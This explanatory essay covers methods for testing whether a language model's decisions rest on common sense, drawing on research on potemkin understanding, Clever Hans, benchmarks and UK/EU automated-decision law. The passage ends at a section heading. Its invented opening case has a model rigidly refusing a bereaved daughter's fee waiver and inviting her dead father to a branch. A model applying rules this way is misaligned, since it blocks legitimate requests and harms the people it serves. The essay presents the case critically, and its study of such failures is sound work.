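# Testing whether a language model's decisions rest on common sense before it is allowed to make them

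## What it means for an automated decision to rest on common sense

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement about things, people and purposes that members of a community expect one another to have. Employees use it at work without being told to. Companies and public bodies now give some of that work to language models, which are programs that generate text. Some let a model decide individual cases, such as whether to refund a ticket, pay a claim or drop a charge. A model can give the same answers as an experienced employee but base them on different features of the case. It may then answer differently from the employee when a request is unusual. Computer scientists, psychologists and sociologists have developed several methods, which measure different things, to check for this difference in reasoning before a model takes over the decisions.

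In an invented case, an electricity company lets a language model decide requests to waive late-payment fees. The company's rules require the account holder to sign the request in person at a branch. In May, a woman writes that her father, the account holder, died in March, that his bank then froze the account he paid his bills from, and that the company has since added two late fees. She encloses the death certificate and asks the company to waive the fees. The model refuses. Its letter offers condolences, explains the signature rule in clear and courteous English, and invites her dead father to visit his nearest branch with photo identification.

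A clerk would not have sent that letter, though nothing in the rules forbids it. She knows that a dead man cannot visit a branch. She also knows roughly that the rule exists to stop strangers meddling with other people's accounts, and sees that a death certificate and the signature of whoever is settling the estate would serve that purpose equally well. She would notice, too, how absurd the letter would look to whoever opened it. The people who drafted the rules left this out because they never imagined a reader who would need to be told. A manager who checked the model's letter only for grammar, tone and accurate quotation of the rule would approve it.

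Most models in use in 2026 would probably get this case right, since deaths and frozen bank accounts come up often in the text that models learn from. The case represents rarer ones, such as an account holder who is in a coma, at sea for six months, or in a town where the company has just closed its only branch.

### Two senses of common sense

In artificial intelligence, "common sense" has mostly meant knowledge of how the everyday world works. McCarthy (1959) made it a goal for computer programs in *Programs with Common Sense*. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*, a later paper on computer vision, quotes his criterion that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it already knows and what it is told. For example, a program told that the account holder has died should deduce that no signature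 will come. The same paper quotes Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project collected millions of everyday facts in a database. For Lenat, common sense was whatever an encyclopedia would assume its readers already knew, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once.

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary, experiential knowledge to achieve ordinary, practical goals, so a store of such facts is not enough. One of its examples of a commonsense fact, "if someone dies, they stay dead", fits the fee case. A system could produce that fact on request and still invite the dead man to the branch, because it did not use the fact when deciding. Brachman and Levesque think people mostly follow routine and call on common sense when something unusual interrupts it. In the fee case, the routine is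 to refuse a request that lacks a signature, and the death certificate is the unusual detail that calls for common sense. They conclude that nobody should deploy a system that purports to be autonomous but lacks common sense. The failures they considered came from GPT-3 and earlier systems. Today's models hold far more everyday facts, but holding more facts does not by itself ensure that a model will use the relevant one in time.

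Sociologists use the term differently, for the beliefs that a community holds and knows that it holds. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) splits this into two parts. Consensus means that a person's own judgement matches the majority's. Awareness means that the person can correctly predict the majority's judgement, whether or not she shares it. People need both to deal with one another, since knowing something helps little if you cannot count on the other party to know it too. The bereaved daughter does not explain in her letter that her father is unable to sign, because she assumes that the company knows this and knows that she assumes it.

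The two senses, facts about the world and shared beliefs, do not always coincide. A community may share a false belief about electricity meters, or only engineers may know a particular fact about them. The fee case involves both senses. It is a fact about the world that the dead cannot sign, and people share the expectation that a decent company would make an exception to the rule here.

A decision is *grounded* in common sense if it is based on the features of the case that a sensible person would consider relevant, and changes when those features change. In the daughter's case, the relevant features include her father's death and her standing to act for the estate, but not her spelling or the order of her paragraphs. The answer should change if her father turned out to be alive, but not if she had stated the same facts more bluntly.

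*How "Common" is Common Sense?*, from the Computational Social Science Lab, points out that the usual definition of common sense as what all sensible people know is circular, because we recognise sensible people by their common sense. Defining grounding in terms of "a sensible person" has the same problem. The practical way around it is to write down which features should count for one kind of decision, then ask a described group of people whether they agree, bearing in mind that people disagree about what is obvious more than they expect.

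### From generated text to a decision

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, *c* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ), it computes the probability P(*w* | *c*) that each token *w* in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the text is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on an enormous quantity of human writing and then adjusting it further, partly towards answers that people rate highly.

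The model's output becomes a decision only when other software acts on it. The company could ask the model a yes-or-no question ("Should we waive this fee?"), compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and choose the more probable answer. Nguyen and colleagues turn model output into survey answers this way. With this method, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same outcome, and the difference between them is no longer visible. Or the company could let the model write the whole letter, with the outcome on a fixed line, and have a short program find that line, update the account and post the letter. A notice on the company's website can be published the same way if no editor reviews it. The model generates the reasons in the letter token by token, just as it generates the outcome, so a reader can't assume that those reasons are what led to the refusal.

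An *automated decision* is one that takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In the European Union, the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) similarly gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", but only if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions: express consent, the performance of a contract, and authorisation by law. Britain has since replaced its version of this article through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and changed a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into a more permissive scheme built on safeguards.

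Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator, explains that phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, the person involved must review the case before the decision takes effect, have the authority to change it, and understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. Occasional spot checks are not enough either, because some cases then go through unchecked. In its impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

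The guidance also distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has already set. If the electricity company used a simple script to reject every form without a signature, the company would have made the decision when it wrote the rule. A model that reads the daughter's letter and weighs it is evaluating her case, which the regulator counts as a decision. Two late fees may well fall below the legal threshold of significance, but they may exceed it for a household already in debt. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently tell which customers would be significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone.

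### Four claims about a good answer

Suppose the company tries the model on ten thousand old requests and finds 95 per cent of its decisions acceptable. People might draw four conclusions from this result, each of which can be true while the others are false: that the model decides correctly, that it decides as most people would, that it errs where people err, and that it reaches its answers in a similar way to people.

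A decision is correct if it follows the law and the company's policy, read in light of the policy's purpose. The correct decision may differ from the one most people would make. For example, most people might waive the fee for a customer with a touching story, even if a fair reading of the policy excludes that customer from a waiver.

Shared error is a separate matter again. Suppose the model and the clerks each get 5 per cent of the ten thousand requests wrong, or 500 each. They could be wrong on the same 500 requests or have no errors in common. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 25 requests. Their accuracy is the same in all three cases. In the first, the model is something like another clerk, but in the other two, most or all of its mistakes are on requests the clerks get right, where nobody has learned to look for errors.

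A model that grants waivers whenever the word "deceased" appears would handle most bereavement letters well. But it would also grant a waiver to a customer whose landlord is deceased, and refuse one to a daughter who writes that "Dad passed in March". Such a rule is an *alien pattern of judgement*, a regular way of deciding that gives acceptable answers in familiar cases but makes different mistakes from people, and in different cases.

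"A similar route" has a stronger and a weaker reading. On the stronger reading, the model must go through something like human thought. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that it ever does. They describe text generation as a random walk over a graph of tokens and argue that plausible wording takes the place of judgement, however closely the output resembles a person's. Their position is strong and contested. The random walk describes how software draws each token from the probabilities, but it does not show what the calculation of those probabilities, P(*w* | *c*), captures about signatures, deaths and the purposes of rules. The weaker reading, grounding, requires only that the decision depend on the right features. A model could meet that requirement through a calculation unlike human thought.

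The company, the daughter and the regulator need different things. The company needs correct decisions, and it needs to know where the errors fall, because it designed its complaint desk and second signatures around the mistakes clerks make. The daughter needs a correct decision in her own case, and an average over other people's requests doesn't help her. She also needs the decision to be grounded, so that it responds to the facts. For significant decisions, the British Act entitles an affected person to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The right to make representations does little for her if the facts she presents don't affect what the system does. A regulator needs evidence of correctness across different groups of customers, and an account of how the system fails that is good enough for a human reviewer to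 act on. It has no particular reason to want a model that resembles people. Agreement with the majority matters chiefly where a rule depends on a community's standard, as when a contract promises "reasonable" treatment.

### Why the route matters when the answers are good

A trial cannot include every kind of request a model will later receive. If the model did well in the trial because it considered the death, the claimant's standing and the purpose of the rule, there is some reason to expect a sensible decision when the account holder is in a coma. There is no such reason if the model relied only on the word "deceased", even though the trial results may look the same.

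Oversight depends on predicting where errors will occur. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that societies have built their checks around human error. Hospitals count surgical instruments, for example, and casinos rotate their dealers. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, become more common with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models err at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they do. Their essay discusses the models of early 2025 and includes no measurements. They also concede that some of the models' odd behavior occurs in people, who change their answers when a pollster rewords the question.

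Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put the problem of foresight into a formula. People choose which questions to give a model, so its accuracy in use is

Σₓ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h* is the share of the work that people give model *f* in the form of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 if it does not. A better model can do worse on this measure. In their example one model can do arithmetic and nothing else; another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Say there are a hundred questions of each kind. Users who see the first model's limits give it only arithmetic, and it scores 100 per cent. Users who see the second model do hard calculus trust it with all three kinds, and it scores 67.

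To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task and used them to measure how well models matched people's expectations. Larger models matched better when the stakes were low but worse when the stakes were high, because brief exposure made people overconfident about the largest models. The strongest model they name is GPT-4, which later systems have overtaken, so the size of the effect today is unknown. The formula holds for any model whose abilities are uneven in ways its users do not expect.

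Scale makes a regular error worse than a random one. Suppose the company receives 200,000 requests a year and one in a hundred concerns a death. If one clerk out of forty misunderstands the signature rule, about fifty bereaved families get a foolish letter, and sooner or later a colleague overhears a phone call and notices the mistake. If the model has the same misunderstanding, all two thousand families get the letter, while its overall accuracy can still be 99 per cent. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. That should help with random errors, but if an alien pattern of error survives the rewording, the model will give the same refusal each time.

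### The case for results over likeness

Many decisions should not be made with human-like judgement. A program that adds up a bill, for example, should not make the mistakes a tired clerk would make. Even Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who rate human judgement far above anything a language model does, call the operations of human judgement "slow, imperfect, and biased". Clerks are harsher on some days than on others, and may be kinder to customers who write the way they do. A model that errs where people err would copy these faults along with people's good sense, so its errors would be easy to foresee but no fairer. Schneier and Sanders accordingly treat making models' mistakes more human-like as one of two options. The other is to design new kinds of checks for the mistakes that models make.

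It is also unclear whether people equate good judgement with the clerk's kind. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, a set of psychology studies, participants listed the qualities of good judgement. "Reasonable" tended to appear with words such as "sensible", "understanding" and "caring", and "rational" with "analytical", "unbiased" and "impartial". In one study, both were among the ten most common terms. The daughter wants someone reasonable to read her letter, but a customer who suspects that the branch favours its regulars may prefer something impartial, and would not much mind how it works.

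This objection works against anyone who wants a model to resemble people for its own sake. It is weaker against grounding, because calling a system reliable is a prediction about future cases. A track record can support that prediction, with little need to know how the system reaches its decisions, when cases are plentiful, resemble past ones and it soon becomes clear whether each decision was right. Card-fraud alerts come close to meeting these conditions, since customers soon report a card blocked by mistake. Fee waivers don't, because unusual requests are rare and a wrong refusal can go unnoticed. A bereaved relative who gets an absurd refusal may simply pay the fifteen pounds, and the company's records then show the request as correctly closed.

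## Why a passed test need not show understanding

The electricity company seldom finds out when a refusal was wrong, so it cannot rely on its own records to judge whether the model reads letters sensibly. It has to test the model beforehand, and the obvious test is the one it already gives new clerks, say ten questions on the signature rule. When a clerk answers all ten correctly, the company lets her handle letters unlike any in the test. It assumes that she answered correctly because she understood the rule, and that she will apply that understanding to new letters. These assumptions work well enough for clerks that nobody thinks about them, but the company needs evidence for each before relying on them for a model.

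### Clever Hans

In 1904 a German horse named Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and recognising playing cards, tapping a hoof to give his answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Sceptics suspected that the trainer was signalling to him, but Hans did just as well when the trainer was away. A German board studied him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine.

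The psychologist Oscar Pfungst worked out how the horse Hans was answering in 1907 by changing the conditions of the test. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly. Questioners gave this signal without meaning to, and Pfungst could not suppress it even when he tried.

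Pfungst learned something because he separated the answer from the cue that usually came with it. The board could have watched another thousand sums set by people who knew the answers without learning more. The electricity company's archive may contain similar cues. For example, if its clerks filed deserving requests under a separate reference code, a model tested on those files could score well by reading the code. Swapping the codes would show whether the model's decisions depend on them.

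### Competence, performance and construct validity

In psychology, a test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the general ability its designers claim it measures. Hans's sums had no construct validity as a test of arithmetic. The same sums are a good test for a schoolchild who works alone on paper, so validity depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions. Mitchell makes this point about licensing exams and IQ tests given to language models. A test that works well for people can rest on assumptions that are false for a system that can memorise an enormous number of similar questions or piece together answers from them.

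A second distinction is between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, the score on a particular test of it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Similarly, a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the required format, yet still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because human participants often get instructions and practice rounds while the model gets only the question.

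So a test score can overstate or understate an ability. Hans's score made him look better at arithmetic than he was, and the child's score makes her look worse at understanding people than she is. Van Duijn and colleagues connect the first mistake with attributing human qualities to a system too readily, and the second with dismissing an ability because the system does not exercise it in a human way.

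A bereaved family is affected only by the model's performance, not by its underlying competence. The distinction still matters to the company when the model fails, because the remedy depends on it. If the model failed because it couldn't fit its answer into one word, the company can allow a longer answer. If it doesn't understand why the signature matters, the company needs a different model or a person.

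### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks AI evaluators should borrow methods from researchers who study babies and animals, because those researchers also work with subjects who can't be relied on to think like adults. The first of her six principles is to watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities everywhere. A monkey that seems to be grinning happily is actually terrified, and a courteous letter of condolence can similarly mislead a manager into seeing human qualities in the language model that wrote it.

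The second, which she considers perhaps the most important, is to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design control experiments that test rival explanations. Her example is a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes struggle up a hill. One puppet helped it and another pushed it down. The babies mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly. The first group replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that flaws in the new puppet scenes had hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found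 no significant preference for the helper. Checking this one claim took seventeen years and several rival teams, and tests of language models rarely get that kind of attention.

Her third principle is to vary the test items in ways that should not matter. She and a colleague, Martha Lewis, took puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and rewrote them for an alphabet in scrambled order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Her fourth principle is to be curious about how the system gets its answers. Her own group, for example, asked models to state the rule behind each solution to a visual puzzle. Her fifth is to distinguish competence from performance.

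The last principle is to study errors and publish negative results. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. A person may also overlook a misprint in a predictable sentence, but a gap that wide suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing the message. Later reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do much better at such tasks, though the likelihood of the message still affects their accuracy. Applying this principle to the fee model would mean checking whether it makes more errors on letters that tell an unusual story.

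### Why a few questions are enough for a person

Mitchell's principles help an examiner look for problems, but they don't explain why a ten-question exam works for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that it works because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single good question reveals the mistake.

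They express this formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For the signature rule, that means every request a customer could send. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1}, which assigns 1 to the strings that count as valid (here, the properly authorised requests) and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*∗, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might hold, both *f*∗ and the human misreadings. A *keystone set* *S* is then a minimal set of cases in *X* for which the following holds:

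if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*∗(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*∗.

Any person who answers the few keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. The interpretations that a language model might have form another set, *F*ₗ. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one, *f*∗, in some other case. Each case that such a model gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

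Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, that is, if models can misunderstand a concept in just the ways people can. This condition is stronger than necessary, since it would be enough for *F*ₗ to contain no wrong interpretation that agrees with *f*∗ on *S*. Both conditions concern the kinds of mistake models can make, and a model's correct answers to the keystone questions cannot establish either one.

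### Three questions about a signature

Suppose the electricity company reads its rule, in light of the rule's purpose, as requiring authorisation from somebody who can prove they are entitled to act for the account. Suppose also that its trainers have seen clerks misread the rule in three ways. Some accept only the account holder's own signature, some accept any request that mentions a death in the customer's life, and some let any close relative sign. The trainers write three questions. In the first, a daughter encloses papers proving that she is her late father's executor. In the second, a grieving neighbour with no authority asks the company to waive the dead man's fees. In the third, a son asks for a waiver on his father's account, but his father is alive and well and doesn't know about the request.

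In the table's fourth case, which is not in the test, a daughter holds a power of attorney for her father, who is in a coma. The last row describes a model that accepts any request containing the word "executor", which appears only in the first letter.

| Interpretation of the rule | Executor with papers | Grieving neighbour | Son of a living customer | Not in the test: father in a coma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
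| Correct (*f*∗) | accept | refuse | refuse | accept |
| Only the holder's own signature counts | **refuse** | refuse | refuse | **refuse** |
| Any bereavement is enough | accept | **accept** | refuse | **refuse** |
| Any close relative may sign | accept | refuse | **accept** | accept |
| The letter contains "executor" | accept | refuse | refuse | **refuse** |

Bold type marks the errors. Each question catches exactly one of the clerks' misreadings, so the company needs all three. A clerk who passes has therefore understood the rule. The model also passes, but it then refuses the daughter of the man in a coma, and it would accept a letter from someone who is quarrelling with his mother's executor and wants his brother's late fees cancelled.

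Three test questions are enough for the clerks because people make few kinds of error, which left only four interpretations to choose between. Without that limit, even if only twenty different requests could ever arrive, there would be 2²⁰ ways of sorting them into acceptances and refusals. Of these, 2¹⁷, or 131,072, agree with *f*∗ on the three test questions, and all but one of them are wrong on some other request. Each further question only halves the number. Training rules out most of the 131,072 for a language model too, since it learns from what people have written about signatures and deaths, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether it rules out enough of them.

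The test also depends on how complete the trainers' list is. A clerk who believed that the rule's only exception was for deaths would pass all three questions but refuse the man in a coma, as the model does. If such clerks exist, the test needs to include the coma case. It would then catch this model too, but not one that looked for "executor" or "attorney".

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

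To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk-cost fallacy. They asked seven models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) to define each concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent correct.

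The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. In the classification task, a model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it produced an example under set constraints, and in the editing task, it changed an example so that it did or did not qualify. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

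After giving a correct definition, the models had overall failure rates of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. Because a coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, the researchers doubled the error rate for that task so that 1 stands for pure guessing. A rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 28 per cent of the classification questions wrong. The other two figures are plain error rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate for generation (0.23) and Qwen2-VL the highest (0.62). DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, was no better overall than DeepSeek-V3 and was worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36).

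The researchers admit that one correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, so they simulated stricter tests in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed these tests did only modestly better on ten further questions.

The most damaging criticism of the study is that it did not measure a human baseline. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, reciting a definition correctly does not establish understanding in people either, and the failure rates measure a gap between reciting and applying that people share to an unknown extent. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that a person who understood these concepts would not make the mistakes given as examples. That is plausible for the rhymes, but it is a judgement about selected cases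 and does not provide a human failure rate. The critic also objects to the paper's doubling of some rates and halves the published figures to undo it, but mistakenly halves those for generation and editing, which had not been doubled. Even so, the critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it the result in a separate query and asked which it was. On a scale where 1 again means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But when models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers, o3-mini's marks differed from those expected in about a third of cases,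 a score of 0.66 on the same scale. So a model that is consistent on one such check can be inconsistent on another.

### Results on newer models

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and better ones have replaced them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up by the first author and a colleague, covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It repeats the self-checking idea with 491 concepts but not the define-and-apply test, so it does not show how often such models would define a concept correctly and then misapply it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 for agreement with their own valid examples and 0.67 for agreement with their own invalid ones. These scores are not clearly better than the 2025 result, though the concepts and prompts were different.

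Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated mistakes that doctors had identified in medical advice. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for medical exam scores. The pattern held between models but not between topics within one model, and with only ten models it may reflect some other difference between them. Still, it is a reason to be wary of relying on a model to check its own decisions. If the fee model misreads the rule when it writes a refusal, it may misread it the same way on review and approve the refusal.

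Several other groups have found a gap between what models know and what they can use, though its size varies. In *CORE* (2025), models that had failed a maths exercise could usually describe the concept involved accurately. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests a more everyday skill, comparing how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. A Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On a second benchmark the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at applying than at understanding. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy by changing how they ran the models,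 which suggests that in some of the failures the models had the ability but did not use it.

Whether models' errors have the structure of human errors, the condition on which the keystone argument turns, has had a more direct test in mathematics. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, used records of real students answering 4,118 questions. Some questions depend on others, as multiplication depends on addition. If *K* is the set of questions a learner answers correctly and Pre(*q*) the set of prerequisites for question *q*, then for each correct answer they calculated

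|Pre(*q*) ∩ *K*| / |Pre(*q*)|,

the share of the prerequisites that the learner also got right. The students satisfied the prerequisites for 72.7 per cent of their correct answers. The eight models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, often solved a question while failing the simpler ones beneath it. They also failed to benefit from worked examples of the prerequisites.

Unlike the potemkin study, this study compares models with people, but its map of prerequisites is rough. A language model labelled the questions with the concepts they required, and when the researchers checked 400 of the labels by hand, only 79.3 per cent were right. A learner who succeeded at random would also satisfy some prerequisites by luck, so the ratio has to be read alongside accuracy.

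Cui and colleagues also found that stronger students could generally do whatever weaker ones could, and more, but that this was much less true of models. So if the electricity company replaces its model with a more capable one, the new model may get some letters wrong that the old one got right.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. The models mentioned inner states less often than people did, and abstract properties more often. Their lists correlated well with one another but poorly with people's, and larger models came no closer to people. The models did reasonably well when they were asked to rate properties instead of listing them. The study doesn't concern decisions about customers, but it makes it harder to assume that a test built around human mistakes will catch a model's mistakes.

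### How people generalise from a few answers

Users, like examiners, infer from a model's success on one task that it will succeed on others. A manager who sees the model handle a complicated estate well will probably trust it with a change of address. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people revised their estimate of a model after seeing its answer to a different question. The survey recorded when people generalise in this way and when they don't.

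For most pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. People learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its right answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and concentrated their survey on those. BERT's predictions suggest that people learn more from a model's failures than from its successes. The average predicted probability that people would revise their estimate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

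Vafa and colleagues then used BERT in place of people to score eight models. Let *b* be a person's confidence that a model will answer a new question correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Someone with these priorities should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). If errors cost no more than successes gain, the threshold is 50 per cent. If an error costs 99 times as much, it is 99 per cent.

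GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) but the worst at 99 per cent (0.379), where the others scored between 0.381 and 0.392. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model gets wrong and on whether people expected it to fail, so people's overconfidence about the largest models lowers GPT-4's score.

The reversal is only about one point, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, with a program's estimates standing in for people's beliefs. A theorem in the same paper is stronger evidence that a better model can score lower. Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and more, and neither is always right or always wrong. People could still choose questions in a way that gives the better model the lower accuracy, because they might give it mainly the questions it fails. The theorem doesn't establish how often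 people choose so badly.

### What behaviour can settle

Some researchers would deny that a model understood the signature rule even if it never made a mistake. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that models produce likely text and do not judge. They list seven points at which this process differs from human judgement: grounding in perception, parsing of a situation, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values. A clerk, for example, has met bereaved people, can tell when she doesn't know enough, and has something to lose if she is wrong. The researchers call the substitution of plausible wording for judgement *Epistemia* and say that it persists even when the answers are accurate. In their view, tests that compare a model's answers with people's are necessary but not sufficient.

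Van Duijn and colleagues review earlier versions of this position. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies he doesn't understand by following a rule book for manipulating symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. It can make small talk, but it fails when the other islander needs help against a bear, because it has learned the words without ever encountering the things they refer to.

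The opposing view is that understanding consists entirely in the right pattern of behaviour. Alan Turing laid the groundwork for it in 1950, when he set aside the question of what thinking is and asked whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. On this view, once we know how the clerk would handle every letter, including the strange ones, and how she would explain and correct herself, there is nothing more to know about whether she understands the rule. Mancoridis and colleagues also define understanding by behaviour. A model understands a concept if *f* = *f*∗ across the whole of *X*, however it computes *f*. They object to exams because exams sample too little behaviour. The usual objection to the view is that an enormous table listing the right answer to every possible letter would qualify, and few people would say that the table understood anything. A defender can reply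 that nobody could build such a table, and that any system small enough to exist must use some real regularity in the cases.

Some positions fall in between. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two replies to the sceptics. One is that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. The other is that a model's words get their reference from the community that wrote the text, much as people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having been there. Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the matter by examining the models' internal representations. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-technology researchers who responded thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

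The company can test the model's behaviour before philosophers settle what counts as understanding. Such tests can show whether the model decides correctly on a given set of letters, whether it agrees with the clerks, whether it errs on the same letters as they do, and whether its decision changes when a relevant fact changes. They can also expose a defect that good scores conceal. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but whose accuracy collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets.

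Some of the sceptics' claims can be treated the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model cannot suspend judgement, because it must always produce an output. But "please send proof that you are the executor" is also an output, and the company can check whether the model writes it whenever the proof is missing and only then. If it does so reliably, the company gets what it needed from a clerk who knows what she doesn't know. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still call the request a linguistic construction that expresses no real doubt, and no test of outputs could prove them wrong.

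A failed test can also show more about understanding than a passed one. One clear potemkin, if it is not a slip, shows that the model's interpretation is not the correct one. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a pass supports a statistical conclusion that doesn't depend on understanding. A model that gets 95 per cent of a random sample of letters right should get about 95 per cent of similar letters right in future. This gives little assurance about unusual letters, because the sample may not include them. If one request in ten thousand concerns an account holder in a coma, a trial of ten thousand requests has more than a one-in-three chance of including no such request.

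## Benchmarks with answer keys

The company's old letters may include no account holder in a coma, but the company can also test the model on published *benchmarks*. These are sets of questions with correct answers supplied, so anyone can score a model on them. Researchers have written many thousands of such questions about everyday situations. The scores cost the company nothing, and the questions cover far more situations than a fee desk handles in a year. How much the company can learn from the scores depends on whether a model can find the answers without common sense, and on who decided which answers were correct.

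### A pair of sentences that differ in one word

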